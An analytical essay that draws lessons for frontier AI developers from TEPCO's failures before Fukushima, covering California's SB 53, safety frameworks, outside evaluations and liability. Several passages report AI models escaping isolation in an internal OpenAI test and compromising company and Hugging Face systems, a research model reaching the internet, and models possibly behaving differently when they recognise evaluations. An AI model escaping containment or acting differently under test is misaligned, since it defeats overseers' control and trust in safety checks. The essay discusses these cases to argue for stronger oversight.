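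A law that holds companies to their own promises does not penalize them for promising too little. Suppose one developer commits to delay any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, while another commits only to "consider further safeguards" in that case. Both then train such a model, consider further safeguards and release it without delay. California could fine the first company for breaching its framework, but the second has probably complied with its own. This gives developers a reason to word their commitments more weakly.

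The first company could also raise a threshold just before a model crosses it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Raising a threshold would sometimes be right, because early thresholds were partly guesses and some will prove too cautious. The attorney general could act if the company's justification was false or misleading, but not merely because the new threshold was too high.

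An audit does not necessarily solve this. The audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have examined whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. Such an audit can usefully establish that a company did what it promised, but gives the auditor no reason to ask whether the promise was enough. Under the White House accord, auditors are to assess whether the controls are working. That could be a broader question if they are free to decide what a working control has to achieve.

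In AI, the common standards that could remedy weak promises come largely from the companies making those promises. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a precaution that none of them takes will not be part of the consensus. Japan's Supreme Court had a similar problem in 2022, when it inferred what TEPCO would have done from what a small number of utilities normally did.

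A company's safety framework can become a safety ceiling much as a regulation can, and perhaps more easily. It covers only the hazards the company thought of when writing it. Once the company can be fined for departing from the framework and auditors check its conduct against it, staff have a stronger reason to ask whether they followed the framework than whether the model is safe. A company that does no more than follow its framework may not feel that it is doing the minimum, because it set the standard itself.

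The regimes differ most when a developer finds a danger that its framework missed. In the EU, the developer must still assess and mitigate the risk, because Article 55 applies whatever the framework contains. In California, SB 53 requires the developer to review the framework once a year and update it "as appropriate". Any duty to act sooner would have to come from another law or from the company itself.

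## What the TEPCO case implies for AI developers, and where the comparison fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies Fukushima to AI developers. It draws on research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the way Japan governed nuclear power had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues fear the same could happen inside AI companies, which may use their most advanced models for long periods to speed up their own research, out of regulators' sight. They want developers to document how they deal with emerging risks and why they make each trade-off, instead of only showing that they complied.

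TEPCO came closer to "overlooking" the risk in its response to the earthquake forecast in 2002 than in 2008, when managers considered the 15.7-metre result and put off acting on it. The trial evidence about the 2008 decision supports more specific lessons. None of the inquiries addressed AI, so these lessons are inferences from what went wrong at TEPCO.

### Lessons from TEPCO's failures

TEPCO's safety and design departments took a gap in the JSCE method as evidence that there was no hazard off Fukushima. A developer can make the same mistake with a law or a standard set of tests. California's law covers only a few routes to catastrophe, and a test suite covers only the capabilities its designers thought of. A developer therefore has to keep looking for hazards that no rule or test addresses, including in models it uses only internally.

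An AI developer can't look for everything, but it can borrow a method from the 2006 flooding study, which assumed that water was already on the site and examined what would stop working. The developer would assume that a model had already got past its controls. This happened at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that models in an internal cybersecurity test circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so a great deal depended on the isolation. A study that assumed the isolation had failed would have examined what the models could reach next.

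When a company's own result is worse than an accepted outside one, the worse result should govern until somebody can explain the difference. TEPCO kept the lower figure and sent the higher one away for study. A developer would have less excuse for doing the same. The 15.7-metre wave existed only in a simulation, and seismologists disagreed about the earthquake it assumed, whereas a team that has found a dangerous capability can usually demonstrate it again. An outside test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than that demonstration, since the testers may have lacked time, tools or skill. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently, a problem that doesn't arise with tsunamis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its analysis that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

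Specialists also need a way to reach the people who decide. TEPCO's tsunami engineers seem to have had only two chances to discuss the danger with Muto. Okuyama compares them with the engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The day before the shuttle exploded in January 1986, those engineers opposed the launch because they feared what the cold would do to the rubber seals. The company's vice-president for engineering agreed with them until a more senior colleague asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

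Senior managers at Chubu Electric heard the whistleblowers and dismissed them, so access alone is not enough. A manager who overrules the specialists should also have to write down why. Yamashita admitted to prosecutors in 2013 that TEPCO's managers had no particular scientific grounds for overruling their specialists. If the company had required written reasons, the lack of grounds might have come out in July 2008, with more than two years left to act.

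Staff should be able to make some decisions without approval from above. On the evening of 12 March 2011, according to Okuyama, Ichiro Takekuro told Yoshida to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1, whose core was melting, because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Yoshida kept pumping, and so avoided making things worse. Similarly, the staff who monitor a training run should be able to stop it without asking permission.

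Muto's request for a JSCE study was defensible, but TEPCO was wrong to leave the plant unprotected in the meantime. It also took almost eleven months to commission the study. A developer that wants more evidence should set a date for its decision and restrict the model until then. This is much easier than what TEPCO faced, since a developer can cut off a model's internet access or limit its use to a few staff within a day, while TEPCO's flood doors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa took about a year.

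OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. TEPCO, by contrast, treated doubt as a reason to carry on.

The last lesson is that a company shouldn't defer to a standard it helped write. TEPCO helped produce the JSCE method and then relied on its academic standing. AI developers may soon be in a similar position. The signatories of the White House accord are to develop common standards, and OpenAI publishes detailed proposals for legislation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mowshowitz, a commentator, thought the bill might be no better than passing nothing because it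 would have overridden so much state law. The companies should take part in this work, since they know the technology best, but they can't then cite the resulting standards as independent evidence that their models are safe.

American courts may not accept common practice as a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care because the tug lacked a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Japan's Supreme Court gave common practice far more weight in its 2022 ruling.

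### A model that passes the wrong test

Suppose a developer sends a new model to an outside laboratory, which tests whether the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The model fails in all 20 attempts, and the laboratory reports that it found no dangerous capability. The developer's own security team then gives the model better tools and more time, and it succeeds in 6 of 200 attempts.

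These results don't conflict. If a model succeeds with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.03 and 20 attempts, this gives about 54 per cent. So even with the better tools, the laboratory would have seen no success more than half the time. An attacker who could try 100 times would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

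A developer that followed TEPCO's example would first compare the official standing of the two results. The company's framework names the outside test, while nobody outside the company has checked the security team's method. The managers would therefore call the security team's finding a trial result and ask the laboratory to study it and revise the test, which would take a year. Meanwhile, they would release the model with its existing safeguards.

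The security team proposes a group to coordinate protective work. A manager asks whether anyone can bring such an uncertain problem to engineers who are busy with the next model, and the proposal is dropped. When an industry body drafts guidance on these tests, the company asks the body to add that the evidence is insufficient. The government learns of the finding a few days before an attacker exploits it.

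All of this could happen without anyone lying, and with a respectable reason for every step. Much of it could also be lawful in California, provided the company's framework made the outside test decisive and its published summary was not misleading.

A responsible developer would hold the release that day. It would also disconnect the model from the internet and limit access to the few staff who need it, because a model can do damage, or a thief can copy it, before its release. The security team would present the result in person to whoever decides on releases and to the board's safety committee. It would also show the laboratory how to reproduce the result, since other companies' models may have passed the same inadequate test. The company would tell the government within days, as Justice Kusano thought TEPCO's executives should have done. It would then set a date for a decision, perhaps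 four weeks away, and agree beforehand on what evidence would clear the model.

If the finding proved wrong, the developer would have lost a month. If it proved right, the developer could strengthen the safeguards, release the model only to vetted users, or withhold it. The developer might not have to abandon the model, just as TEPCO could have protected Fukushima Daiichi without closing it permanently.

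OpenAI did part of this with its Astra model. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that OpenAI first thought Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own safety framework, and concluded after further tests that it did. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and doing so committed the company to stronger safeguards. OpenAI looked for more evidence and let it count against its own product, which TEPCO did not do with the 15.7-metre result. However, the classification does not show that the safeguards were strong enough, and OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had met it.

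### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains the difference.

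The word "expects" makes this stricter than the reasoning of TEPCO's managers, who doubted the forecast partly because there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima. A company that takes into account what it expects has to respond before there is a precedent.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than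 two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view and had not seen the unredacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

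By then Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. He adds that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

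This compares well with TEPCO's conduct in an important respect. Anthropic treated a forecast as enough reason to declare that it had crossed its own threshold, and it did so in a document that investors would rely on. It had also given an outside evaluator the private figures within months, whereas TEPCO withheld its calculation from NISA for more than two years and ten months.

But Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than its private one. TEPCO did a more serious version of this when it cited its accepted tsunami height while keeping a calculation of a much higher one inside the company. Anthropic's policy already counted expectations in August, so the company could arguably have declared the threshold met then. It made the declaration five days after METR's criticism, so it is hard to know whether it would have done so unprompted.

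Declaring that a threshold has been met also protects nobody until the company acts. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the doubled pace of development with calls for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### How much the outside evaluators could establish

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

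However, Anthropic could redact whatever was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers accelerate. That may well be a good reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which is a pity because a company's spending is some of the best evidence of its priorities. TEPCO had spent much of its nuclear budget on keeping its reactors running more of the time.

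METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that let Anthropic veto their entire review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although the company removed nothing. Even an honest evaluator in this position can have much less power than an inspector with a legal right to enter. The Diet commission obtained its evidence about the blackout rule only by using its power to demand documents. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a similar step, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

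Outside review has exposed faults in Anthropic's reasoning and may have improved it. METR (2026) examined a February report in which Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, but thought Anthropic had not supported it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Poor evidence should not be excused because the conclusion was correct, since TEPCO's trust in the JSCE method also looked harmless until the 2011 tsunami.

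Anthropic has been candid about some failures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that in August the company disclosed an 11-month gap in the filters meant to catch attempts to get help with biological weapons, and downgraded its February verdict. A responsible operator should make such disclosures, but the gap shows that a company can describe a safeguard accurately and not notice for months that it is switched off.

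### OpenAI's pause

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that developers could make them as rigorous as those in nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

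By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases along with new physical and technical controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes some of these controls. OpenAI now trains these models offline, automatically halts a job if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The pause shows that a developer can interrupt its most valuable work for safety and survive. The Tokyo High Court thought a shutdown was too drastic to expect of TEPCO without strong evidence of a large tsunami, partly because the public needed the electricity. Delaying a training run by eleven days does not cut off anyone's power, so a developer can reasonably stop on weaker evidence.

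But OpenAI acted after an incident. TEPCO also worked quickly once the danger was obvious, sealing the buildings at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa within weeks of the accident. The harder test is whether a company will stop because of a finding that has not yet caused any trouble. OpenAI had already paused some work for two weeks and tightened its procedures in August, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, but these measures were not enough to keep a model from reaching the internet the next month. The company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

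In May, OpenAI (2026) described its internal practices as going beyond current legal requirements. That is probably true, but American law still requires so little that the comparison is not very informative. Outside testing is more informative. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which METR and three other organisations work inside the company as assessors. If they can check such repairs and publish what they find, they will provide a check that NISA never had at TEPCO.

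### Is AI too poorly understood for the comparison?

Tsunami engineers could use centuries of records and wave equations to estimate how often the sea would exceed a given height, but AI developers have no comparable hazard curve. The Decoder reported that METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete become unreliable above 16 hours of human work, and that a version of Claude Mythos was the first model to reach this range. The methods may therefore stop working once models are capable enough for measurement to matter most.

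This difference is real, but TEPCO's managers also argued that the science was unsettled, and the case is largely about what a company should do while it remains so. They could have protected a power supply without knowing the exact height of the wave. The objection is stronger against the interim measures, because a TEPCO engineer could at least find the openings through which water would enter, whereas a developer may not know all the ways around a restriction. If every doubtful signal stops a project, staff may also become reluctant to look for signals. A developer needs to respond in proportion to the risk, but nobody can yet give it a number like the nuclear designers' one in a million.

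Other differences make a developer's responsibility greater. A developer creates the capability that makes a model dangerous and can choose not to, whereas TEPCO did not cause the tsunami. Developers also replace their models within months, so a study as long as the one TEPCO wanted from JSCE would still be unfinished when the model was replaced.

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear power when they warn about extinction or call for licences, but resist much lighter rules such as the EU's AI Act. Nuclear safety engineers assume that small failures can combine into a catastrophe, so they regulate every part of a plant, down to the concrete. Khlaaf thinks AI companies do the reverse when they set aside existing harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, to concentrate on hypothetical ones. Her other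 objection to the analogy is that scientists understood how a nuclear catastrophe could happen, while nobody had a scientific basis for predicting when, if ever, artificial general intelligence would emerge.

The last point was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The hazards that led OpenAI to pause were intrusions and escapes by actual models, and no theory of general intelligence is needed to take those seriously. Her argument about small failures fits Fukushima Daiichi very well, since flooded switchgear made two surviving generators useless there. Khlaaf's real complaint is that companies borrow the drama of nuclear power without its discipline, and the principle of operator responsibility is part of that discipline. (She is against licensing AI in general, because it consists of ordinary software and hardware and a licence would keep the basic tools in a few hands.)

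### The race between developers

TEPCO faced little competition, but a frontier developer that delays a model may lose customers, staff and influence to a less careful rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and proposed common rules that would require all developers to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

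The argument is persuasive when applied to a year-long pause, but much less so when applied to most of what TEPCO got wrong. A developer would lose almost nothing by letting specialists speak to the chief executive, recording why a manager overruled them, or telling the government about an alarming result. Cost, workload and doubt about the science were enough to make TEPCO wait, even without pressure from a rival. A company that blames the race for every delay in safety work is probably using it to hide some of these reasons too.

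Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Companies can make the easier choices now, but the harder ones may need rules that bind everyone. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that neither was stopping.

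### No licence, and the case for nuclear-style liability

A nuclear operator can lose its licence, which gives it some reason to take its prime responsibility for safety seriously. A frontier developer in the United States has no comparable licence to lose, so it may have little reason to accept a burden that the law doesn't impose.

TEPCO's licence did not make it careful, however. NISA had the power to stop reactors but hardly used it over tsunamis, and TEPCO later admitted that it had not pursued the flooding risk partly because it feared a long shutdown or the loss of its permit. A licence can therefore encourage a company to hide a hazard as well as to fix it. AI developers without a licence have less to fear from being honest, but they still need to face some consequence for failing, and liability is an obvious candidate.

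*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the nuclear liability model to AI. A frontier developer would be liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they could claim only against the developer. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it.

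Insurance matters because a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and so has too little reason to prevent one. Trout also expects compulsory insurance to reduce the "winner's curse", in which the insurer that most underestimates a poorly understood risk offers the lowest price and wins the business. Insurers would have their own money at stake, so he expects them to model the risks, monitor and advise developers, and lobby for stricter regulation. He does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

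Exclusive liability suits the principle of prime responsibility, since it stops a developer from passing the blame to its suppliers or customers. Including near misses also makes sense, because a developer would then pay for the harm done by an event that might have been much worse. An insurer that examined Fukushima Daiichi in 2008 might well have asked why so much of the electrical equipment was in basements.

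But Japan already had strict liability and compulsory cover when TEPCO decided to wait. Even by the time of the accident, the cover was only 120 billion yen per site, less than 2 per cent of the 7.1 trillion yen in compensation that TEPCO had agreed to pay by September 2021. An insurer that covers so little of the possible loss has little reason to study the rest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, a treaty under which private, national and international cover adds up to at least 1.5 billion euros, also a small fraction of the cost of Fukushima. As Kierans and colleagues say of the American system, a cap limits what the operator pays but not the harm.

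An insured event would also be hard to define. Whether a reactor has released radioactive material is usually clear, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Lawyers could dispute for years whether the intrusion at Hugging Face "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Trout's proposal would probably improve on the present position, where a victim may have to prove what a developer knew. The Japanese experience suggests that the amount of insurance cover matters as much as the liability rule, and that a duty to report findings before anyone is hurt is still necessary.

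### Can "the developer is responsible" become an excuse?

NISA left TEPCO alone on the grounds that operators are responsible for safety. Governments could easily do the same with AI developers. An official who cannot judge a model's safety can call it the developer's responsibility, and a developer that dislikes regulation will agree. The lessons drawn from TEPCO's conduct could then be used to argue for trusting companies to reform themselves.

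The principle never meant this. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires the state to ensure that the operator meets its responsibility, and Justice Miura would have held both TEPCO and the state liable. The developer must look for danger even if the government fails to check, and the government must still check. In its proposals on frontier governance, OpenAI itself has asked governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to impose security requirements on developers.

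If the developer with the 3 per cent result decided to keep quiet and release its model, American officials would depend largely on the developer, or on an employee willing to report it, to learn of the finding. They also have no general power to stop the release. NISA, by contrast, could have demanded TEPCO's calculation and ordered the company to act on it.
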